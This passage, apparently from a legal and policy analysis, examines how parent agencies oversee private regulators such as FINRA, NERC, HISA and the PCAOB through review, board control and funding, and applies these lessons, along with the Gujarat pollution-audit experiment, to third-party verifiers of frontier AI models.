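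The agency can act on some failures without statistical evidence. For example, a single case is enough if a repeat assessment finds a dangerous ability and the files show that the verifier skipped a test it had promised to run.

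## Reviewing its individual decisions, and what US courts require

Inspections can show a parent agency that a private regulator often decides badly, but they don't help a broker the regulator has wrongly barred. To help that broker, the agency needs the power to review individual decisions. This power also matters constitutionally in the United States, where courts may strike down a law that lets a private body punish people if no public agency has enough control over that body. Courts disagree about how much control is enough.

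### How a penalty travels upward

A broker who loses FINRA's internal appeal has 30 days to apply to the SEC, which can also take up a case on its own initiative. On review, the SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, or send the case back to FINRA, but it can't increase the penalty. A broker who loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

The SEC reviews the case afresh and is the only public body that weighs the evidence and decides for itself what happened. The court accepts the SEC's findings of fact if there is substantial evidence for them, even if the judges would have decided differently. Suppose a broker's emails could mean either that a customer had agreed to a trade or that she hadn't. The SEC can reject FINRA's reading of them, but a court would uphold whichever reasonable reading the SEC chose.

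It also matters whether the review comes before or after the penalty takes effect. An appeal to the SEC pauses a fine or suspension, but a bar on an individual stays in force unless the SEC orders otherwise. The SEC had Robbi Jones's case for nearly five years, and clearing her at the end could not have restored the work she lost in that time.

NERC has to file each penalty with FERC, along with the record of the case, and the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after the filing. In the meantime, the utility can ask for a review or FERC can start one. FERC can affirm, change or cancel the penalty, or send the case back. A review does not automatically pause the penalty, so a utility that doesn't want to pay before the outcome must ask for a stay.

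HISA's penalties take effect sooner. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a trainer whose horse tests positive can accept the charge or contest it before an arbitrator. An administrative law judge can then review the case afresh, followed by the FTC, which may decline to do so, and finally a federal court. Fines and suspensions remain in force throughout unless the judge or the FTC grants a stay.

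Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, describes a veterinarian who still had two buckets of a substance in his trailer two weeks after a ban on it took effect. After its investigators searched the trailer, HISA fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. HISA accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban, had forgotten about it and had not tried to use it on a horse. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

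### Two coal cases

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution lets a private body regulate others only if a public agency keeps final control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 law that let the largest coal producers, together with the miners' representatives, set binding wages and hours for all other producers. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form." The producers were regulating their own competitors, and no official could overrule them.

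Congress passed a new law the next year. Producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). An industry could therefore draft the rules as long as officials made the final decision.

Appeals courts have repeatedly upheld the SEC's arrangement with private regulators such as FINRA on similar grounds. The SEC can change these regulators' rules and reviews their penalties afresh, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Duncan reads the same cases more narrowly, because no court in them decided whether a private body may hold the power to investigate and punish.

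### Horse racing and an expelled brokerage

HISA lost its first case in the Fifth Circuit in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a horseshoe rule, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question HISA's choice. After Congress let the FTC rewrite HISA's rules, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits accepted the rulemaking.

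The federal appeals courts split over enforcement. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit upheld HISA's powers to investigate and punish, and the Eighth Circuit did the same in 2024. The Fifth Circuit held them unconstitutional in July 2024, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in October, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024).

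A month later the D.C. Circuit considered FINRA's attempt to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion is FINRA's heaviest penalty, and because membership is compulsory, it would probably have closed the firm before the SEC could review the case. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the court held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that expulsion before SEC review was unconstitutional, and it barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA could still go ahead with its own hearing.

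The ruling concerns the expulsion of a firm. A permanent bar can end a person's career in much the same way, so the reasoning might extend to a bar like Jones's, but the court did not extend it to such bars.

### *Consumers' Research* and the return of the HISA cases

In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, its first major ruling on the subject in decades. The case concerned a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) program that collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet services in poor and rural areas. A private company projects how much the program will cost, and the FCC uses the projections to set what each telecommunications company pays.

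The Court upheld this arrangement. The FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and reviews its actions afresh. The company must follow the FCC's rules and makes no policy, and its projections have no legal effect until the FCC approves them. However, the FCC's rules treat the projections as approved if it takes no action within 14 days. The Court evidently cared more about whether the FCC could step in than about how often it did.

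On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court told the Sixth Circuit to reconsider its HISA ruling in light of this decision and also sent back the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' cases. The two courts that have ruled again each reached the same result as before.

The Sixth Circuit upheld HISA's governing law again in December 2025. The challengers had attacked the law on its face, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The court thought it plainly could, because the FTC can reverse any penalty after a fresh review and can use its power over HISA's rules to restrict investigations or require HISA to get permission before suing anyone. HISA itself had proposed a rule in September 2025 requiring FTC approval for subpoenas and lawsuits. The court left open whether HISA may sue in federal court on its own initiative, which HISA had never done.

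The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again in June 2026. Judge Duncan's opinion counts subpoenas, searches and charges as enforcement, and these all happen before the FTC has any role. The opinion compares HISA to a private group of car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and issue tickets. Few people would say the police were enforcing the speed limit merely because they could later cancel the group's fines. Many of those charged will also settle, so the FTC may never review their cases.

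The Fifth Circuit also rejected the idea that the FTC could fix the problem with a new rule. Congress gave HISA the power to investigate and sue, and an agency can't use a rule to reassign a power that Congress assigned by statute. The court contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can investigate and sue brokers itself, take over the enforcement of FINRA's rules, withdraw FINRA's registration and remove its directors for cause.

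The Fifth Circuit is right that a review years later is a poor remedy for an abusive search. But HISA's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, and if the FTC had to approve every investigation in advance, it would take back much of the work Congress gave to HISA. The two courts disagree largely about how to read one statute. A legislature can avoid this dispute by specifying in a new law which steps need the agency's permission, instead of leaving the agency to add those requirements later.

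The split remained unresolved in the latest filings. In July 2026 FBT Gibbons reported that the Eighth Circuit had still not ruled again and that the Fifth Circuit had stayed its own decision, so HISA continued to operate there except in Louisiana, where a separate ruling blocks it. Oklahoma and others had asked the Supreme Court in May to hear their appeal from the Sixth Circuit (*Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's August 28 response, describes HISA as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC.

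A Texas racetrack company, Gulf Coast Racing, has filed another petition, arguing that HISA's directors are in effect government officers, whom the Constitution requires public officials to appoint. In September the docket-tracking website Supreme Court Report estimated a 28% chance that the Court would hear the case, compared with about 4% for a typical petition.

### Which powers the courts require

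| Power of the parent agency | How the courts have treated it |
|---|---|
| Final say over the rules | The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all rely on it to uphold HISA's rulemaking |
| Fresh review of penalties | The Sixth Circuit relies on it to uphold HISA's enforcement; the Fifth Circuit considers it insufficient |
| Review before a penalty takes effect | The D.C. Circuit requires it before FINRA expels a firm; the Fifth Circuit counts its absence against HISA |
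| Control over investigations and lawsuits | The Fifth Circuit requires more than HISA's law provides; the Sixth Circuit is satisfied that the FTC could impose controls by rule |
| Choosing the board and approving the budget | The Supreme Court counted both in the FCC's favor; the Fifth Circuit upheld HISA's rulemaking without either |
| Inspecting the private regulator's work | The courts speak of "surveillance", but none of these rulings requires inspections |

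An agency may not need the power to write the rules itself. FERC cannot rewrite a NERC standard, but it can reject one as contrary to the public interest and order a replacement. The FTC originally had no comparable power over HISA's policy choices. FERC's powers therefore probably satisfy the test, although none of these cases decided the question.

Courts also do not require an agency to use its powers. The Sixth Circuit said its conclusion would be the same whether the FTC turned out to be demanding or lenient. The doctrine protects people from private power, and firms have little reason to sue a private regulator that never punishes them. It therefore guards mainly against overreach, and a law can satisfy it while doing almost nothing to prevent a private regulator from being lenient or using outdated methods.

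### When a verifier would exercise government power

The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would mostly meet the courts' requirements, because they could only recommend changes. In *Consumers' Research* the Supreme Court said that an agency may use private parties' recommendations as long as the agency makes the decisions. A verifier's right to see a developer's records and question its staff comes closest to government power, because the Fifth Circuit treats investigation as a government function. But the developer chooses the verifier, and only a court could fine a developer that refused access.

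California's SB 813 raises even less difficulty because no company has to hire a verifier. The federal doctrine limits what Congress can delegate, but the Sixth Circuit notes that state constitutions contain similar limits.

The position would change if a developer needed a verifier's approval to release a model, because a private body could then keep a product off the market. The Third Circuit considered a similar problem in *Cospito v. Heckler* (1984), where patients at a New Jersey psychiatric hospital lost federal benefits because the hospital had lost its private accreditation. The court upheld the system because the government kept ultimate authority over the standards. An AI agency would probably need at least that authority, along with the power to overrule a verifier's refusal.

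A developer refused by one verifier could try another, which makes any one refusal less damaging. The law could make the first refusal binding to stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but that would give the verifier more power over the developer and strengthen the case for agency review.

The review would have to be fast. If a developer releases a model every 90 days, an appeal as long as Jones's would span about 20 releases. One option would be to let a refusal block the model for up to 30 days while the agency reviewed the evidence afresh. The refusal would lapse unless the agency confirmed it. A month's delay would be expensive but would rarely put a company out of business, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in *Alpine* would probably allow it. The Fifth Circuit might object that a private decision had taken effect before any official had approved it.

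A legally safer option would be to treat the verifier's refusal as a recommendation and have the agency issue the order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already work this way. But a dangerous model could be released while the agency was deciding, so this option needs officials who can judge technical evidence within days.

Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would raise harder questions because they could set requirements and fine their clients, much as HISA does. Under Dean Ball's proposal, developers would at least have chosen to take part, but the victims who lost their right to sue would not have consented. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether people who sign up to HISA's rules, as everyone in covered races must, give up their right to object to its powers.

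US courts mainly ask who makes the final decision, while EU law also limits how much judgment a delegated task can involve. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a bill for a scrap-metal levy that private bodies had calculated on behalf of a European institution. The European Court of Justice ruled for the company and held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use can be checked against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy. A verifier that ran a fixed test with a set pass mark would satisfy the *Meroni* doctrine fairly easily. It would be much harder to delegate a binding decision on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the FRONTIER Act's standard. The Court was more permissive in a 2014 case about short selling, when it let an EU financial agency hold emergency powers,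 but that agency was a public body and the law set detailed conditions for using those powers.

### Who can appeal an assessment

The FRONTIER Act provides for no appeals, so a developer that receives an unfavorable assessment can only dispute it in its written response or look for another verifier. If the assessment is too favorable, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people at risk will see too little of it to object.

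Appeals in other industries have the same gap. A broker can ask the SEC to overturn a FINRA fine, but a customer cannot appeal FINRA's decision not to bring charges. The SEC can make up for this by bringing its own case against the broker.

If only AI developers could appeal, appeals might make verifiers more lenient. Suppose a verifier issues 50 unfavorable findings and 50 favorable ones, and gets five of each wrong. Developers appeal all the unfavorable findings, and the agency reverses the five wrong ones. Nobody appeals the favorable findings, so those five mistakes stand. The verifier's only recorded errors are then cases where it was too strict, and the easiest way to improve its record is to fail fewer models.

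The agency should therefore review some favorable findings on its own initiative, choosing a few at random and others when an employee, a rival verifier or a state attorney general raises a concern. It should review these afresh, because a deferential review would let through any finding that a reasonable verifier could have made. As long as unfavorable findings are only recommendations, the agency can review developers' appeals more lightly to save its experts' time. If unfavorable findings become binding, courts will probably expect the agency to review them afresh too.

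The agency also needs to be able to withdraw a favorable finding, and the FRONTIER Act provides no way to do so.

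## Choosing and removing its board

An agency that picks the people in charge of a private regulator can influence all of its decisions. Reviewing those decisions one at a time is slow, and the agency will never see most of them. The SEC has the power to pick leaders at the PCAOB but has much less of it at FINRA. FERC chooses nobody at NERC, and the FTC chooses nobody at HISA.

### Four boards

| Private regulator | Who chooses the board | Who may serve | Parent agency's power to remove members |
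|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | The SEC, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve | Five full-time members, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants | At will |
| FINRA | Member firms elect seven governors, and the board fills most other seats | Industry and public governors, with the public ones in the majority | For cause, after a hearing |
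| NERC | A committee of stakeholders, including utilities and electricity users, elects the trustees | Trustees with no ties to the companies that own, operate or use the grid, plus NERC's president | No express power |
| HISA | An independent nominating committee chose the first members and recommends their successors | Five members from outside the horse industry and four from within it | No express power |

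Congress wanted PCAOB members to understand auditing but be independent of auditors. Under the U.S. Code, a chair who is an accountant must not have practiced in the five years before joining the board. Members may not hold another job or share in an audit firm's profits, but they may receive a fixed pension from a firm.

NERC's trustees must be independent of the utilities, yet the utilities help elect them. A trustee who wants another term therefore has some reason not to annoy the utilities. FINRA's public governors don't depend on brokerages' votes. The SEC must approve any change to the rules for selecting FINRA's governors, but it doesn't choose them.

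The SEC can remove a FINRA governor or officer only after a hearing, and only if that person willfully broke the law or FINRA's rules, willfully abused the position, or failed without a reasonable excuse to enforce the rules. It therefore could not remove a governor just for voting year after year for weak but lawful rules.

### *Free Enterprise Fund* and the two layers of protection

PCAOB members originally had the same protection but lost it in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The PCAOB had inspected a Nevada accounting firm, Beckstead and Watts, criticized its audits and opened an investigation. The firm and a nonprofit it belonged to sued, arguing that the board was unconstitutional because the president had too little control over it.

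Two layers of job protection limited the president's control over the board. The SEC could dismiss a PCAOB member only for good cause, and the Court assumed, as both sides had agreed, that the president could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the president thought a PCAOB member was doing the job badly but the SEC found no good cause, the member would stay, and the president could not fire the commissioners merely for disagreeing.

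The Court held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection from removal were too many for officials who exercise significant executive power. It struck out the layer protecting PCAOB members and left the rest of the law in place, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. The government had argued that the SEC had enough control through its power over the board's budget, rules and penalties. The Court replied that the SEC could not properly supervise individual members if it had to "destroy the Board in order to fix it."

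The ruling did not apply to FINRA. Both sides had accepted that the PCAOB, though legally a private nonprofit, was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that stronger job protection might be appropriate at truly private bodies. If Gulf Coast Racing's pending petition succeeded, HISA would also count as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

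### Replacing the board, 2017 to 2026

The SEC did not use its new freedom immediately. Until 2017, PCAOB members could nearly always expect to finish their terms and often to serve a second. That year SEC chairman Jay Clayton replaced the whole board. He hardly needed the power to dismiss anyone, because one seat was vacant, two terms had expired and a third was about to expire.

The SEC dismissed a PCAOB chair for the first time on June 4, 2021. William Duhnke, a former Republican Senate aide, had 16 months left in his term. Progressive groups and senators had complained that he favored the audit firms, and a former board member had accused the board of ignoring investors (Ho, 2021, *SEC Removes PCAOB Chairman Duhnke, Seeks to Fill All Board Member Positions*). The SEC also invited applications for the other four seats, though it eventually kept one sitting member.

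Two Republican commissioners voted against the removal. In their *Statement by Commissioner Peirce and Commissioner Roisman on The Commission's Actions* (2021), they accepted that the dismissal was legal but warned that replacing the board with every administration would defeat the purpose of staggered terms and make it harder to recruit good people.

Under its new chair, Erica Williams, the board moved quickly, completing seven projects that covered 24 rules and standards and imposing record penalties. One of the standards, QC 1000, set rules for how audit firms check the quality of their own work. The SEC approved it in September 2024 by three votes to two, with the Republicans opposed, according to GRIP's *SEC approves new PCAOB Quality Control Standard QC 1000*. Peirce (2024) agreed that the old standards needed replacing but thought the PCAOB had rushed the new one.

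In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The House passed the plan on May 22 as part of a large tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214. Skeptics doubted that the SEC could quickly match the PCAOB's inspections. The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for them, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget. The plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. As Flook (2025) explained in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, the parliamentarian ruled on June 19 that the provision was not truly budgetary, so it would have needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority.

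Less than four weeks later, the new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, gained much of the same control without a vote in Congress. Williams told staff on July 15 that she was resigning at Atkins's request, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair's Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025). Her term had more than four years left.

In January 2026 the SEC filled four of the PCAOB's five seats at once, naming Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm EY, as chair, along with three other new members. Two members had to leave before their terms ended, as Ho (2026) noted in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*. If everyone had served a full term, the SEC would have had only one seat to fill by then and could not have replaced a majority until October 2027.

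Policy changes followed. The PCAOB had already postponed QC 1000 by a year after Williams left. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In September it cut back QC 1000. The original standard required firms auditing more than 100 listed companies to have at least one independent person evaluate their judgments about their own quality controls. The PCAOB (2026) removed that requirement before it took effect, along with one that made firms design a quality-control system even if they did no audits under its standards. It also cut the time firms must keep quality-control records from seven years to five. The SEC approved the changes on November 2, and the standard is due to take effect on December 15.

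### Democratic control or changing standards

On one reading, the power worked as the Supreme Court intended. Voters chose a president who favored lighter regulation, the president's appointee changed the board, and the public knows whom to blame if audits get worse. The government can also use the power to remove a regulator who is too lenient. If Duhnke was too close to the audit firms, the old law would probably have protected him, because being friendly to industry is not willful misconduct.

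On the other reading, the PCAOB's legal purpose has been the same since 2002, and its strictness should not depend on who won the last election. *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Ho, 2026) quotes Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, as saying it had become "customary" to replace the board when political control of the SEC changes. He found it harder to see members as purely technical experts and thought lower pay followed naturally from the more political role. Frequent replacement also gives firms a reason to delay complying with new requirements. For example, a large audit firm that put off hiring an independent reviewer in 2024 avoided the expense altogether.

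Both readings fit the facts, although the changes to QC 1000 are smaller than one might expect from the political fight. Most of the standard stayed in place, and the vote was unanimous. George Botic, whom the previous SEC leadership had appointed, voted for the package but regretted that it removed the reviewer requirement entirely. He would have considered keeping it for the five firms that audit more than 500 companies.

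At-will removal makes a private regulator follow its parent agency. This prevents drift when the agency wants strict regulation but can cause it otherwise. Replacing boards with each administration is a hard practice to give up. Peirce had warned against it, but the SEC did it again in 2026 while she was still a commissioner.

### Whether public members make a regulator stricter

The evidence is thin and not very encouraging. In a 2010 article, the economists Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared US medical licensing boards between 1993 and 2003. They reported that boards disciplined doctors more often when they were larger, had more staff or were organizationally independent of the state government, but that public oversight made no apparent difference. This suggests that an outsider on the board is a poor substitute for investigators. However, more discipline is not always better. The results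 also may not carry over to AI, because these were state bodies dealing with individual doctors.

The PCAOB's history also suggests that a rule about members' professions can keep an industry from holding a majority but doesn't determine what the majority will want. The limit of two accountants has applied to every board since 2002, and both Duhnke's board and Williams's met it.

### One standard-setting body or several verifiers

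Government appointment would suit a single body that wrote the minimum tests for all AI verifiers, but it would work poorly for competing verifiers. With five verifiers and five directors each, the agency would have to find 25 people who understood frontier AI and did not work in the industry. A new administration could replace all of them within months, so the verifiers would tend to become strict or lenient together. The agency might also hesitate to revoke the license of a verifier that its own appointees had overseen.

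A single standard-setting body would need some protection from sudden political change, because a model approved under temporarily weak tests could do lasting damage. Staggered terms help only if members can expect to finish them. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at will. Protecting the body's members from dismissal without cause would therefore probably add only one layer of protection, which is easier to defend under *Free Enterprise Fund* than two, though the Court has since become more skeptical of protections against dismissal.

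A safer design would let the body recommend tests and leave the Under Secretary to adopt them. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned turning the PCAOB into a "purely recommendatory panel" as one way Congress could fix the problem. Members of such a panel could have secure terms because they would not exercise government power. The Under Secretary could still reject a strict test, but publishing the panel's recommendations would make any rejection public.

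The agency can regulate who may run the verifiers and who may do their work. *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (Ho, 2026) reports how Logothetis defended dropping the independent reviewer from QC 1000. He argued that a reviewer whom the audit firm chose, paid and could remove would want to preserve its relationship with the firm. AI developers will have the same power over their verifiers. Logothetis's argument supports giving that power to someone else at least as well as it supports having no reviewer. Investors on a PCAOB advisory group had asked the board to keep some form of independent challenge.

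### Eligibility rules, cooling-off periods and a public seat

Eligibility rules are the easiest of these controls to apply before licensing. A law could bar AI companies' current employees, investors and major suppliers from a verifier's board, much as the horse-racing law bars people with a financial interest in the horses it covers. Former employees are a harder case because they may know the most about frontier models but still own shares in the company that built them. The PCAOB's rule is useful here because it distinguishes a share of profits from a fixed pension, which stays the same when an audit firm does well. Shares in an AI company are more like a share of profits, since their value may depend on whether the company's next model passes. Verifiers' directors and assessors should therefore have to sell such shares, or at least stay out of assessments that could affect the shares'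 value.

A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between a regulator and the industry it oversees. PCAOB members may not practice before the board for a year after leaving, and the board's rules can bar former staff from doing so for up to a year. This stops them from representing a client before the board, but not from taking a job with an audit firm. In 2015 an inspector left the PCAOB for KPMG, taking confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Others at the PCAOB later leaked more, and KPMG staff used the information to revise audit files before inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

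A cooling-off rule should treat people who join a verifier from an AI company differently from people who leave a verifier for one. Someone who joins from an AI company could start immediately but not work on that company's models for a year. A complete ban on such hires would exclude many of the people best able to find a dangerous flaw. Moves from a verifier to an AI company are more worrying, because an assessor who hopes for a job with a client has a reason to please it now. A one-year wait would make the job less attractive. It would also protect confidential tests, because if the developer releases a model every 90 days, about four releases will have passed before the assessor arrives, and many of the tests should have changed.

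Such a rule would have to be in the law or the license conditions, because California, where several leading AI developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining another company. Audit law restricts the auditor instead of the worker. An audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could get rid of a strict verifier by hiring its lead assessor. The agency could prevent that by fining the developer for the hire or by choosing the replacement verifier itself.

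A public seat would give one director the job of representing the people a model might harm. That director could easily be outvoted, and the medical boards give little reason to expect stricter decisions. The seat might be more useful as a source of information. A director sees staffing cuts, lost clients and arguments over whether to fail a model, none of which has to appear in a report to the agency. For this to work, the agency or another outside body would have to choose the director, and the law would have to let the director report concerns despite a director's usual duty of confidentiality.

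## Controlling who pays it and how much

A private regulator with good directors can still fail if the firms it checks can stop paying it. Who pays, who sets the amount and who chooses the regulator are separate decisions. Listed companies pay for the PCAOB, for example, but they can't negotiate the charge or switch to a rival, as they can with the auditors they hire.

| Private regulator | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who chooses it |
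|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Listed companies and brokerages, through a compulsory levy | The PCAOB proposes a budget and the SEC approves it | Congress created it, and audit firms have no alternative |
| NERC | Electricity users, through charges on their suppliers | NERC proposes a budget and FERC approves it | FERC certified it as the only body of its kind |
| FINRA | Member brokerages, through fees and fines | FINRA, though the SEC can suspend a fee change | Brokerages have no practical alternative |
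| Audit firm | The company it audits | The company and the auditor negotiate | The company, through its board's audit committee |

### Levies that nobody can refuse

The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is about $362 million. Most of it comes from listed companies, which pay in proportion to their market value. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's payment is overdue, so few companies refuse to pay. The PCAOB can't profit from the penalties it imposes, because the law requires that money to go to scholarships for accounting students.

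This protects the PCAOB from the industry but not from the SEC, which cut the budget by 9% from about $400 million in 2025 and roughly halved the chair's pay. A smaller budget can remove waste or leave fewer people to inspect audits. The SEC made these cuts without having to change any rules or explain which audits the PCAOB should stop inspecting.

NERC, whose budget exceeds $100 million a year, charges electricity users through the companies that supply them, roughly in proportion to their power use. Penalties reduce later charges, so NERC does not profit from punishing utilities.

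A compulsory levy tempts a regulator to spend the money on projects outside its remit. In FERC's 2012 audit of NERC, the auditors questioned whether some of NERC's activities fell within the legal duties that the levy exists to fund. NERC disputed parts of the audit, and in January 2013 FERC approved a settlement requiring NERC to adopt written criteria for deciding which activities the levy could pay for.

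FINRA spends well over $1 billion a year and has more freedom, because the SEC does not approve its budget. It also keeps the fines it collects. Its policy is to ignore fines when setting staff pay, but a policy is easier to change than a statute.

The SEC's main control over what SROs charge is the power to suspend a new fee. In July 2018 BOX, an options exchange, introduced fees for connecting to its network. The SEC suspended them in September because BOX had not shown that they were reasonable and fair. BOX filed connection fees again in November and in February. The SEC suspended them within weeks each time, and in March 2019 it disapproved all three filings. BOX could collect each set of fees until the SEC suspended it, which would not be possible if the SEC had to approve fees in advance.

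### The Public Oversight Board

Before the PCAOB existed, US audit firms paid for their own overseer, the Public Oversight Board. The profession set up the board in 1977, and it supervised audit firms' reviews of one another. Its members were respected outsiders, but its money came from a section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association.

In January 2000 the SEC published a report that found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, mostly by staff who owned investments in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the Board to review the other large firms for the same problem. In May the association's section told the Board that it would not pay for these reviews.

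The firms could constrain the Board by withholding money for work they disliked, without replacing its members or disputing its findings. The Board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the SEC's chairman announced plans for a new body without consulting it. Congress created the PCAOB that July and funded it through the levy.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays an auditor comes from factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year.

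The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

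The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system while 233 switched to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
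- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

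Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations in the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some cheating probably remained, since the auditors' particulate readings still bunched below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system, a difference Duflo and colleagues later put at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, but the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A few very dirty plants in the old system account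 for part of the difference. Limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those plants' high readings were genuine.

### Which changes mattered

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and they probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with a fixed fee. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

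The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could have contributed. The evidence that back-checks helped is weaker. Auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, apparently because they realized that they could be back-checked there too.

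Increasing government inspections had much less effect. A parallel trial roughly doubled inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in a preliminary analysis that the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. They suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

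Gujarat's government adopted the audit reforms in January 2015.

### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

AI developers have the same reason as the factories to prefer a lenient checker, but three differences make it risky to expect the same results.

Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution but chose not to. A college could check a reading by repeating it with the same equipment at the same outlet. An AI verifier may work honestly and still miss a dangerous ability, because tests for such abilities are less reliable than pollution measurements. Changing how the verifier is paid would reduce leniency but would not improve its tests.

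The factories also had reason to fear an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could only recommend changes, so an accurate report might have less effect on a developer unless the government was ready to act on it.

Finally, Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while there are few AI developers. A verifier with four clients might do only about 16 assessments a year, so checking 20% of them would mean about three back-checks, too few to rank verifiers by accuracy and pay them accordingly. An agency could instead base the bonus on how many planted weaknesses each verifier finds. It could also back-check every assessment, which would be expensive per model but feasible with so few developers.

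Random assignment can work with only a few verifiers. With three, a developer would still get its favorite a third of the time, but a verifier could not get more assignments by being lenient.

### Why a fixed fee leaves the client in charge

Both the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 let the developer choose and pay its verifier. SB 813 bans result-based pay, which prevents a developer from paying more for a pass, but the ban doesn't affect whether the developer renews the contract. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $5 million a year whatever it finds, and $1 million of that is profit. If a favorable report would keep the client for ten more years and an unfavorable one would lose it, an honest unfavorable report would cost the verifier $10 million in profit, even though no payment under the contract depended on the result.

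The FRONTIER Act's rules on funding disclosure would let the government see how much a verifier depends on each client, but would not reduce that dependence. EU audit law goes a little further by requiring an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for three years in a row to discuss the threat to its independence with that client's audit committee. A verifier under a strict 15% cap would need at least seven clients, probably more than a specialist in frontier AI could find. California's agency could still write a looser limit into its criteria, because under GovBuddy's text of SB 813 it must consider whether financial relationships affect a verifier's judgment.

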